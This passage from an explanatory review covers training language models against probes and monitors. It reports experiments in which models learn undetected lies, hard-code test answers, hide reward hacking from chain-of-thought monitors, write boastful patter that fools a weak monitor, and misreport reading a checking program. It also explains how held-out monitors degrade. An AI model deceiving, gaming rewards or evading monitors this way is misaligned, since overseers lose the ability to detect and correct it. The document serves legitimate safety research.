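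GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, so the model can try several answers to each prompt and discover what escapes the probe. Cundy and Gleave also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall. The DPO models learned the reviewers' general preference for lies, but they had little chance to search for lies that would escape the probe.

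The strength of the KL penalty also mattered when recall was about 70%. A strong penalty kept GRPO models honest by holding them close to a model that was already honest, but with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At the weakest setting, every answer followed the same stock formula about initial reports, which apparently fooled the detector. When recall was about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. A more powerful reward model, the part of the system that learns to predict the reviewers' verdicts, generally made deception worse, probably because it was better at learning which lies went unpunished.

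Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the activations of the original, fixed model, so the trained models could evade it only by changing what they wrote. One model trained with a detector of 57% recall lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of those lies scored below the alarm threshold. The model largely evaded the detector, but many of its lies still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them while raising more false alarms.

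Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. This trend is encouraging, but the results also show how much training can erode a detector's recall. At 99% recall, even a model that always lied would have produced undetected lies in only 1% of its answers. Since the largest model produced them in 14%, the detector's recall on that model's lies must have dropped to 86% or lower.

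The detector also has to suit the task. At a recall of 90%, a detector trained on the right kind of data flagged 1.9% of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's honest answers, while detectors trained on other datasets flagged at least 43%. Every false alarm goes to an expert, so false alarms at the higher rate would eliminate most of the savings that justified the system.

### Probe labels without a reward for bad behaviour

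Using probes as labellers is less risky when bad behaviour is not rewarded. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a one-billion-parameter model write five replies to each of many toxic comments. A probe or an ordinary text classifier picked the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. After training, Wehner and Fritz fitted new probes to test whether toxicity was still easy to read from the activations.

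| Who labelled the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, training with the text classifier made toxicity harder to read from the model's activations than training with probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that to tell preferred from rejected replies, a model has to keep the features that probes detect. But in all three cases, DPO shows the model only pairs of texts and never the probe's scores, so any difference must come from which texts the labeller chose. The result also rests on one random seed and measurements that Wehner and Fritz call noisy. The toxicity figures come from 100 prompts, so 11% and 14% differ by three replies.

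In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the same model to imitate toxic comments and added a frozen probe's score to the loss. This reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%. The probe's AUROC was 0.942, slightly below the 0.974 without the penalty, and a new probe reached 0.973. They think training lowered all the scores while keeping most of their order, much as in the example of activations moving across a boundary. This time, using the probe had no advantage over training without probes.

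### Rewards from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, used probes to train the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 to produce fewer hallucinations, or confidently stated falsehoods. One set of probes located factual claims in the model's text and estimated whether they were false. When these probes flagged a claim, the model had to stand by it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes, run on a frozen copy of the model, graded the withdrawals and corrections, and their scores became the reward. The rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if a large language model that searches the web had done the grading.

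The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer false claims unprompted, and the rest came from the corrections and their effect on what the model wrote next.

Goodfire also says that the probes still work as monitors after training. The main evidence is a test of the grading probes, which had supplied the reward. The trained model wrote 32 candidate corrections for each false claim, and a probe helped choose the best. The results were nearly the same whether the probe read the trained model's activations or the original model's. This is good evidence that training did not disrupt the features the probe relied on, although it comes from a single run and only tests how the probe ranks corrections.

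Goodfire used separate probes to detect hallucinations and never used their scores as a training signal. On the trained model's text, 85% of these probes' flags were correct, but they caught only 56% of the false claims. These figures therefore don't show what happens to a monitor when a model is trained directly against it. Goodfire accepts that the model might learn to fool the grading probes with further training.

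Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, later compared this approach with that of Libon and colleagues. As a probe on a frozen copy, they used the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless text. Rewards from this simple probe led to less harmful behaviour than continuously updated probes did, at the same level of general ability, and left the trained model easier to monitor. In a separate experiment on reward hacking, letting gradients flow through the probe suppressed the cheating but badly damaged the original probe's ability to detect it, though a new linear probe still could.

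Fel and colleagues found that the original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient flowed through its score. Blocking the gradient doesn't guarantee reliability, however. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that a reward penalty can be enough to teach models to defeat activation monitors.

### When a new linear probe is not enough

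Fel and colleagues distinguish three ways training can defeat a probe. The concept the probe detects can drift to a different direction, in which case a new linear probe finds it. Training can erase the concept from the layer the probe reads, so no probe there will work. Or the concept can survive in a non-linear form.

Information can remain in a model's activations in a form that linear probes can't detect. For example, suppose two numbers in the activations, a and b, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the model treats a request as harmful if they have the same sign and harmless if they differ. Neither number alone predicts whether a request is harmful, and no weighted sum of the two has an AUROC above 0.5. But the product a × b is +1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one. A developer who fitted only linear probes would conclude that the information was gone,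 even though the model could still use it.

Fel and colleagues observed something similar in an image model. They tried to stop it from relying on the background to classify birds by removing that concept from its activations. Information about the background sometimes remained in how pairs of activations varied together, and a probe that could multiply activations recovered it. In most of their experiments, though, a new linear probe could recover it. They recommend testing a range of probes, from the original to more flexible ones, before deciding whether a concept has moved or disappeared.

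### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

In March 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers may train a model on its final output, but never on how it reached that output or on a tool that analyses how it did so. People use such tools to discover that a model is misbehaving, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Mowshowitz extends the prohibition to indirect pressure, including any use of a monitor's findings that affects this model or another one. He quotes an earlier warning by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect.

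Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research in this area in February 2026. Libon and colleagues agree with him that both the benefits and the risks need more empirical study. Supporters of the research point out that all training uses imperfect proxies for what developers want, and that people generally accept training on outputs even though models learn to game those too. Some goals may also be easier to specify using a model's internals than its outputs. For example, activations might show whether a model behaved well for the right reason or only because it noticed a test, which outputs rarely show.

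Critics reply that a developer needs at least one check that training hasn't touched. If a model learns to produce outputs that only look good, its reasoning may reveal the problem, and if the reasoning becomes unreliable, its activations may. If those become unreliable too, the developer has nothing left to examine. Critics also fear that companies would adopt a useful technique without waiting for evidence that it was safe. Defenders answer that interpretability is a collection of tools, and that breaking one linear probe need not break the other tools. They add that these tools haven't yet been shown to work as a final safety check, so it is unclear how much would be lost.

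People who favour the research can still disagree about which methods are dangerous. One worry is that regularly refitting a probe during training pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe, whereas training against a frozen probe may leave the concept where a later probe can find it. The experiments by Libon and colleagues mostly count against this, since new probes worked well after training with updated ones. But training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, with 16 prompts per step. And when the team fitted probes from scratch after every step, some of the model's later layers became harder to read, which is a small sign of the feared effect.

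More generally, one can judge the danger by how easily a model can re-encode the feature that the probe reads, and how much it gains from the behaviour that the probe is supposed to prevent. If a model can re-encode the feature without disrupting its computation, training will probably produce that change before it improves the behaviour. If the model needs the feature in its present form, changing the behaviour may be easier.

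How hard it is to evade the detector, and how much reward evasion earns, explain much of the difference between the experiments. Shifting activations past a frozen linear probe is very easy, so the models did it even though their training gave them no reward for being harmful. If the probe is updated during training, it follows the shift, so the evasion doesn't last. If the probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained can't shift them and can change only its wording. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, undetected lies earned the highest reward, so training favored rewording whenever the detector missed enough lies and the KL penalty was weak. Developers seldom know in advance how hard evasion will be, and a more capable model may find easier ways to re-encode a feature.

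*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models on interpretability tools, but supports research into other designs. Its example is the human brain, where merely believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger an innate response. The essay argues that the brain's reward system must therefore respond to particular patterns of activity in the person's learned model of the world, which is roughly what a probe-based reward does.

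## Does a monitor kept out of training stay informative?

One compromise in the dispute over training on interpretability tools is to train on some signals and check the result with held-out monitors, whose scores never affect training. Machine-learning researchers have long tested models on data held out of training for the same reason. With monitors, this works only if the held-out ones stay informative after training on the others. A reader commenting on *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* made this assumption, writing that training on a probe ruins that probe but uncorrelated ones keep working, so the real trouble starts when a developer has trained on them all.

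People who agree on keeping a monitor out of training disagree about which signal to protect. A critic commenting on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* wants to keep interpretability tools as the "held-out test set for alignment", whereas Baker and colleagues advised protecting the chain of thought. Wehner and Fritz used probes for both purposes, training against some and judging the result with others fitted independently. All these approaches fail if training on one signal also changes another that nobody trained on, an effect researchers call feedback spillover.

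### Penalising only the output

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, tests a simple version of the plan. The developer penalises what the model outputs and never shows the grader its reasoning. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that the penalised behaviour can disappear from the reasoning anyway. The cause lies in the way reinforcement learning updates the model:

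update = average of [R × gradient of log-probability of the reasoning] + average of [R × gradient of log-probability of the output, given the reasoning]

Here R is the reward for solving the task minus the penalty on the output. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so training the model to produce safe-looking outputs can make everything it writes look safer, including its reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover.

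The other mechanism is called conditional spillover. The model writes its output after its reasoning and tends to keep the two consistent, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely. Suppose an agent can solve a task only by reading a forbidden file. Its output mentions the file 60% of the time when its reasoning does, and 20% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for solving the task and a penalty of 1 for mentioning the file in its output, its average reward is 0.4 when its reasoning mentions the file and 0.8 when it doesn't. Training will therefore favour reasoning that doesn't mention the file, even though no grader has read the reasoning.

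Each mechanism has its own remedy. A developer can counter parametric spillover by using two models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that writes the output, an idea from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. But the mind is still rewarded more for reasoning that leads the face to a clean output. The other remedy, reward targeting, removes the output penalty from the first term of the update, so the reasoning is reinforced only for solving the task. In the example, open and silent reasoning would then both receive a reward of 1. But reward targeting doesn't prevent parametric spillover in a model with a single set of weights, so Drori and colleagues also combined the two remedies.

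The experiments covered three tasks, with results averaged over 10 runs for each set-up. The reasoning score was the output penalty computed on the chain of thought, and it was never part of the reward.

| Task | What the penalty targeted in the output | Effect on the reasoning | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B has to submit an answer that it can find only in the program that checks it | Mentions of the checking program | Fewer mentions, though the model still nearly always submitted the right answer | No spillover, and the reward stayed high |
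| Qwen-14B factors the derivative of a polynomial | The derivative written out in full | The written-out derivative vanished | Most of it returned, at the same reward |
| Qwen3-4B answers a question whose randomly chosen answer appears in a hint | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions stayed about as common as without a penalty, but the reward fell close to zero |

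The first and third tasks give the clearest evidence, because the model had no other reliable way to find the answer. The polynomial task is harder to interpret. Its prompt included examples that used the product rule, which avoids writing out the full derivative, so the model may partly have changed its method rather than hidden the one it was using.

The team had seen the effect earlier in a four-billion-parameter model, using the first word penalties they tried. In some outputs, that model wrote that it could not read the checking program, even as it read the program in the same turn. When a language-model judge supplied the penalty, the model solved 11 percentage points fewer tasks than without a penalty, so hiding the behaviour seemed to reduce performance. That loss may shrink with more training. In a single run four times as long, the judge's average score on the reasoning fell to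 0.05, where 0 means no mention of reading the program, and the model solved 87% of tasks, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs.

Drori and colleagues conclude that training on outputs generally causes spillover, while OpenAI found that two large training runs did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. Both findings can hold if spillover mainly suppresses what the output penalty targets. In Drori and colleagues' three tasks, the penalty targeted exactly what the reasoning score measured, while OpenAI averaged over 13 evaluations of many different behaviours. The model could also succeed at the three tasks without using the penalised words in its reasoning. Drori and colleagues accept that reasoning a model needs to solve a task is much harder to suppress.

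Redwood Research suspects that spillover already affects commercial models. In a critique of Anthropic, it guesses that Anthropic's models reveal considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that the accidental exposure of reasoning to graders isn't the main cause. Anthropic's models don't sharply separate thinking from answering and sometimes think in the output, so pressure on the output could easily carry over to the reasoning. If a model has merely become less inclined to mention something, asking it may help. OpenAI found that follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint, made its models easier to monitor, mostly because of the new chain of thought rather than the new answer. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they don't show whether the method would work after strong spillover.

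### Six monitors and one cheating model

Reasoning and output are both text from the same model, so spillover between them is perhaps unsurprising. A probe and a language model that reads text seem much less alike. In 2026 the AI safety group Aether Research tested whether training against one kind would damage the other. It trained Qwen3-8B on short programming exercises that reward a program for passing one public test, so the model can cheat by hard-coding the expected result. Apart from a small penalty on length, the reward was

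reward = T − λ × S

where T is 1 if the program passes the test and 0 otherwise, S is a monitor's suspicion score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Many runs used λ = 1. To encourage cheating, the team also tried λ = 0.5 and a penalty that grew from 0 to 1 during training.

Four of the six monitors came from two language models, a weak one (Claude Haiku 3, with an AUROC of 0.9 on sample cheats) and a strong one (DeepSeek-chat, 0.99). Each model was used once with only the output and once with the chain of thought as well. The other two monitors were linear probes, one for deception and one for cheating on exercises like these. Each monitored run used one monitor in the reward and held out the other five. Control runs had no monitor in the reward.

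Both probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so any loss of accuracy had to come from a change in what the trained model wrote.

### Measuring separation with d′

To tell evasion from degradation, Aether Research tracked two numbers. One was the average suspicion score of the cheating programs, which falls when the model evades a monitor. The other was d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how far apart the scores for good and bad cases are:

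d′ = (average score of bad cases − average score of good cases)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, d′ determines the AUROC. Pick one bad case and one good case at random. The difference between their scores averages d′ × σ and has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so the bad case has the higher score with probability

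AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5.

In one run, the team trained the model against the weak monitor that read both reasoning and output. The strong monitor that read the same text was held out of training. Its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. If the scores follow bell curves and the threshold allows 5% false alarms, recall would fall from 98% to 35%, a severe loss for anyone using the monitor as an alarm.

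The model had learned to write, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect and excellent. The monitors failed in different ways:

| Monitor | Scores of cheating programs | Scores of honest programs | Separation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak language model, in the reward | Fell to about zero | Also low | None |
| Strong language model, held out | Stayed high | Rose | Reduced |
| Probes, held out | High | Rose to the same level | None |

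The model used the same suspicious patter when its code was honest. The patter completely fooled the weak monitor, but it led the strong monitor and the probes to flag honest work. A developer who checked only whether the held-out probes still flagged cheating would have missed this problem, because the probes flagged cheating along with everything else.

### Spillover in both directions

Across all the runs, training against either kind of monitor, probe or language model, also affected the other kind. Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors considerably worse at separating cheating from honest work, and perhaps harmed them more than it harmed the other probe. Training against the weak language-model monitors harmed the probes, while training against the strong ones improved most of the other monitors.

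In the control runs, where no monitor affected the reward, most monitors still became slightly worse, probably because the model cheated more as training went on and its text changed. The team subtracted this decline before attributing any effect to the penalty, because otherwise ordinary change in the model would have looked like spillover.

The frozen copy may help explain why training against a probe harmed monitors that read text. With the frozen copy, the model could lower the probe's score only by changing its text, which the language-model monitors also read. A safeguard for one monitor can therefore shift training pressure onto another.

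These findings are tentative. The team used one starting model and one kind of task, with a few dozen runs in total, and the error bars are wide. The averages for lost separation include only runs in which the model cheated in more than 10% of its answers at some point. Some held-out monitors degraded more than the monitor in the reward, and the team can't explain why. It also could not have predicted whether training against a language-model monitor would help or harm the probes, or how training against the probes would affect the language-model monitor. The experiments show that spillover can happen between very different monitors, but not how common it is.

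### Why the strong monitor was hard to fool

The size of the reward helps explain why the model rarely evaded the strong monitor. In runs where the model stayed honest, it passed the test about 60% of the time, so its average reward was about 0.6, assuming that honest work raises no suspicion. With λ = 1, a cheat that always passes gets 1 − S, where S is its suspicion score, so cheating gets a higher reward on average only if S is below about 0.4. When the strong monitor did give a cheat a lower score, it was often 0.9 instead of 1.0. That raises the reward from 0 to 0.1, still far below the reward for honest work.

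Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model tries. If slightly better disguises still get less reward than honesty, training is likely to make the model honest before it finds a disguise that works. Some pressure to disguise cheating remains, because a reward of 0.1 is better than nothing on an exercise that the model can't solve honestly. A lower λ also weakens the protection. With λ = 0.5, cheating yields a net gain on average once its score is below 0.8. A more capable model might also find a convincing disguise at once, without first trying those that get less reward than honesty.

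On the few occasions when the strong monitor's suspicion scores for cheating fell, the weak monitors' scores fell by at least as much. Aether Research extrapolates that a model able to fool the strong monitor completely might also fool the other five. The observed drops were small, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen if the strong monitor failed completely. But if the extrapolation is right, developers couldn't count on weaker held-out monitors to catch a model that had fooled their best one.

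### Resetting the threshold

When one monitor's average suspicion score fell, the averages of other monitors tended to fall too. This was less true of d′. If that pattern holds elsewhere, held-out monitors will be evaded more often than degraded, and a new threshold can make many of them useful again.

For example, suppose a held-out monitor gives honest programs an average score of 0.30 and cheating programs 0.60, with scores in each group normally distributed and a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.47, it catches 90% of the cheating programs and flags 4.5% of the honest ones. After training, the averages fall to 0.15 and 0.40, with the same standard deviation, and the old threshold catches only 24% of the cheating programs. But d′, the distance between the averages in standard deviations, has fallen only from 3 to 2.5, so lowering the threshold to 0.32 catches 79% of the cheating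 programs while still flagging 4.5% of the honest ones.

A developer can set the new threshold using only honest outputs, by choosing the score that 4.5% of them exceed. But without known bad outputs from the trained model, the developer can't tell whether recall at that threshold is 79% or 5%. A new threshold would also have barely improved detection in the run with the boastful model, because the probes gave honest and cheating programs the same scores.

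### When the other monitor survives or improves

Other experiments are more favourable to held-out monitors. In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, researchers trained open models with a reward that combined the task with a reasoning monitor's approval. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating. Linear probes on the activations behind that reasoning had high recall even after the text monitor failed. This supports keeping a probe in reserve when training puts pressure on the text. But high recall alone doesn't show that the probes remained useful, because the probes in Aether Research's experiment came to flag everything, which would also have given them high recall.

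Spillover can even be beneficial. Anwar and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model with their reward for informative reasoning, then tested how well several monitors could predict from part of the reasoning whether the answer would be unsafe. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, one CoT monitor's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. A linear probe improved from 71.4% to 80.2%, and its accuracy rose on two other benchmarks. The training targeted only text, so making the reasoning more informative seems to have made the activations easier to read too.

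### A monitor that never entered the reward

A monitor can lose accuracy even if no monitor plays a part in training. In an older example, *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) simulated a self-driving car with two separate parts. The controller, a neural network, learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The safety monitor, a conventional program, used laser measurements from its own sensor to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The monitor never changed, and its alarms did not influence the controller's training.

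Terrosi and colleagues saved five versions of the controller during training and tested each on 2,400 simulated trips. They recorded each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, then replayed it with emergency braking enabled in the last two seconds before any crash. This showed which crashes the monitor would have prevented. The table compares the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

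| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

With the fifth controller, the car crashed 26% less often than with the second when the monitor was off, but 18% more often when it was on. A developer who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as before would have underestimated the fifth controller's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

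The monitor's success rate depends on the mix of dangerous situations the controller creates. Suppose the monitor prevents 90% of crashes in easy situations and 20% in hard ones. If the controller gets into 80 easy and 20 hard situations, the monitor prevents 76 of the 100 crashes and 24 happen. If further training cuts the easy situations to 20 and leaves the hard ones at 20, the monitor's success rate drops to 55%, but only 18 crashes happen. For the car to become less safe, training must also create new hard situations. With 20 easy and 30 hard ones, 26 crashes happen, which is two more than before the further training, even though the total number of dangerous situations has halved.

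The simulation shows that separate sensors and a different kind of program do not guarantee that a monitor will stay effective. Its numbers don't carry over to real cars, because the controllers were immature and crashed far more often than any real vehicle could, and because the replay method allowed the monitor to prevent crashes but never cause them. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem can occur, and they leave open whether training on the monitor's alarms would make it worse.

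In a similar case, Anwar and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics without a monitor in the reward, with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to write plausible reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the fault. The CoT monitor's accuracy fell sharply. The reward depended only on the final number, so nothing required the reasoning to support it.

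Training documents can also make a model's reasoning less informative to a monitor. Before Anwar and colleagues repaired the customer-support model, it was trained on documents about monitoring that included a threat to shut it down if its reasoning revealed concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward was based on the chain of thought, but the model still learned to make its deception harder to read.

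### Evidence for calling a monitor held-out

A developer who calls a monitor held-out should first be able to show that neither its scores nor the text it reads ever reached the reward. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of attempts expose the reasoning to the graders, as in Anthropic's largest accident, this check has about a 0.02% chance of missing the error. An earlier error at Anthropic affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Automated tests and closer inspection of the last stages of training would be better suited to errors like that.

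Isolating a monitor doesn't rule out spillover, so the developer also needs measurements from the trained model. These should include the monitor's average scores on the model's own known good and known bad outputs, the d′ or AUROC, and the recall at a threshold chosen after training. A control run without the training penalty would show how much of any decline the penalty caused. Measuring several times during training would also help, since the monitors in Aether Research's runs tended to degrade gradually. However, a developer who adjusts the training in response to these measurements has begun to feed the held-out signal back into it.

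A more demanding test is whether the held-out monitor catches a copy of the model that has learned to fool the monitor used in training. Aether Research is considering a similar measure for future work, the rate at which a held-out monitor would miss a cheating model at the end of training. Such a test needs many training runs. If a held-out monitor catches the cheating model in all of 10 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it does so in all of 30 runs, the limit is about 10%. These limits apply only to the kind of model, task and training that the developer tested.

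## Is it safer to use the signal only to select outputs or models?

A developer can use a monitor's score without training on it, by using it to choose which of several answers to show a user or which of several trained models to release. Neither choice changes a model's weights, but both still favour whatever the monitor misses. How much this matters depends largely on what the developer does after rejecting an answer or model.

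### Filtering and retrying

In the earlier example, the service's monitor had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Filtering cut the share of bad outputs from 20% to 2.6%, or 20 of the 780 that passed. If the monitor always gives the same output the same score, running it again would catch none of those 20. If its scores vary a little, as a language model's can, a second run might catch some, but not the ones it misses every time. A different monitor with the same error rates but unrelated errors would catch 18 of the 20 and bring the share down to about 0.3%.

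Random errors are also less harmful than systematic ones when the verdicts are used in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compared real monitors with simulated ones that gave a wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time. The simulated monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn.

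The 2.6% figure applies to a service that withholds every rejected output without retrying. If the service retries until an output passes, the result depends on how the bad outputs are spread over requests. If every request has the same 20% chance of a bad output, 2.6% of accepted outputs are still bad. But if the model always misbehaves on a fifth of requests and never on the rest, each attempt on that fifth has a 10% chance of passing the monitor, so one passes after ten attempts on average. Every request then ends with an accepted output, and 20% of those outputs are bad, the same as with no monitor. Even with a limit of 32 attempts, a bad output passes on about 97% of the requests where the model misbehaves.

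Baker and colleagues tested filtering on their coding agents by drawing up to 32 solutions to each task until one passed the chain-of-thought monitor. Midway through training, the ordinary agent often produced no acceptable solution in 32 tries, because it cheated so often and wrote so openly about it. The agent trained with the monitor's verdict in its reward almost always got a solution accepted, but filtering made almost no difference to how often it cheated. Training against the monitor had an early advantage, which ended as cheats made up a growing share of this agent's accepted solutions while the ordinary agent's share stayed low.

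Filtering the ordinary agent took many attempts and left many tasks unsolved. However, after 32 rejections in a row the developer can at least see that there is a problem, whereas the other agent delivered cheats that looked acceptable. More generally, Baker and colleagues note that rejection keeps the good and bad outputs that pass in their original proportion, while reinforcement learning can shift that proportion towards whichever kind is easier to learn or earns more reward. In the service example, the original proportion is 38 to 1.

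### Picking the highest score

A developer can also use best-of-n selection, which means generating a fixed number of answers, n, and keeping the one with the best score. An answer can only be picked if the model writes it, so a trick that appears in a share p of answers can be picked at most n × p of the time. For example, a trick that appears in one answer in 10,000 is picked at most 0.16% of the time when n is 16, whereas training on the score could make the model use it every time.

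Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a known limit on how far best-of-n can move the overall distribution of outputs, measured by KL divergence:

KL(selected outputs ‖ original outputs) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 answers this distance is about 1.8 nats, and it grows slowly with n. But Wahi warns that a small distance doesn't guarantee safety, because the scorer may make its worst errors on answers close to those the model already gives. If a trick appears in 5% of answers and always gets the top score, selecting the best of 16 answers will pick one with the trick 56% of the time.

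Developers usually judge a scorer by its average accuracy, but best-of-n keeps only the output that the scorer rates highest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that selection can therefore make outputs worse even when the scorer does well on average and the weights don't change. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold beyond which stronger selection no longer improves true quality. As selection gets stronger, quality may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall before it rises.

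Robot-control models show the same problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as the pool of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, helped only modestly.

### One probe as selector and as reward

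In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) compared using the same probe for selection and for training. They trained a half-billion-parameter model to write equations that combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. They then fitted a linear probe to predict from the activations at the end of the reasoning whether the answer would be right, and it had an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 67.0%, from 54.9% for a single answer.

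Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy, measured by an exact checker, fell from 57% to 32%. In another run, started from an earlier version of the model, every attempt ended up with at least three stock features of careful reasoning, such as the phrase "step by step", compared with 15% of the normally trained model's attempts. These features correlated with correct answers in the normally trained model's attempts, so they could help the probe predict correctness, but the correlation almost disappeared once the model was trained to raise the probe's score.

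The comparison used one small model on one task, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be with other models or tasks. It does distinguish clearly between the two uses, because an exact checker could grade every answer.

Selection can still affect the weights if it decides what a model trains on. In a further experiment, Yeung and Ramaswamy generated eight attempts per problem, kept the four with the best probe scores, and trained the model on those, using the exact checker's reward. Accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 1.5 percentage points, but the number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Selecting by probe score had changed the model even though the score was never part of the reward. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites a case in which researchers removed the cheating from one model's outputs and trained another model on the rest, and the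 new model still cheated.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a robotics study from 2026, found no benefit even from selection. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, on the robot-control model Octo. Some features seemed associated with success, so the researchers used them to choose among candidate movement sequences. The chosen sequences had much higher feature scores than randomly chosen ones, but the simulated robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, compared with all four for the unmodified model.

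Choosing at random also led to success in one of four episodes, so the features may not have caused the drop. The intervention itself may have disrupted the robot's movements. Four episodes are too few to distinguish a useless signal from a slightly helpful or harmful one, but the study shows that a selector can raise an internal score substantially without making success more frequent.

### Steering by the probe that judges the result

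Selection can only choose among outputs the model already produces. Steering changes the activations while the model is writing, again without changing the weights. If a probe's score is z = w · h + b, the obvious way to lower it is to subtract a multiple of w from the activation h:

new score = w · (h − αw) + b = z − α‖w‖²

If w has length 2 and α is 0.5, the score falls by exactly 2, even if the change has no effect on the rest of the model. The developer therefore can't use the same probe on the shifted activations to tell whether steering improved the behaviour, and has to examine the outputs instead.

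A direction that works well for reading a property can work poorly for changing it. Suppose one activation is the sum of a behaviour signal and noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves the signal. Steering against this probe lowers the first activation and raises the second by the same amount, so half of the fall in the probe's score comes from an activation that carries no information about the behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that, in general, a probe's weights depend on how activations vary together as well as on how the good and bad cases differ.

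Researchers have found such gaps between score and behaviour in experiments. When Yeung and Ramaswamy steered their original model along the probe's direction, accuracy changed no more than when they steered it along random directions. After they trained the model on the probe's score, steering along the probe's direction gave 8 percentage points higher accuracy than steering along a random direction, at one of three steering strengths. They interpret this as a sign that training gave the direction a causal role, but with about 100 test cases, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

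*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction to make answers more accurate, and none consistently helped on new questions. One direction, found by reinforcement learning, raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied how a model's persona drifts during long coding sessions. In a 32-billion-parameter model, steering brought an internal measure of the persona back towards normal, but a judge's rating of the model's visible behaviour did not recover. These tests are small, and steering along other directions can change behaviour, but they show why a better internal score is poor evidence that steering worked.

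### Choosing among finished models

Suppose half of a company's candidate models are misaligned. A test passes 10% of the misaligned ones and 95% of the others. The chance that a model that passes is misaligned is

(0.5 × 10%)/(0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 95%) ≈ 9.5%

If the company discards each model that fails and trains another independently, this figure stays the same however many attempts it takes. Rejected models don't influence later ones, so the model that passes is a random draw from all the models that would pass.

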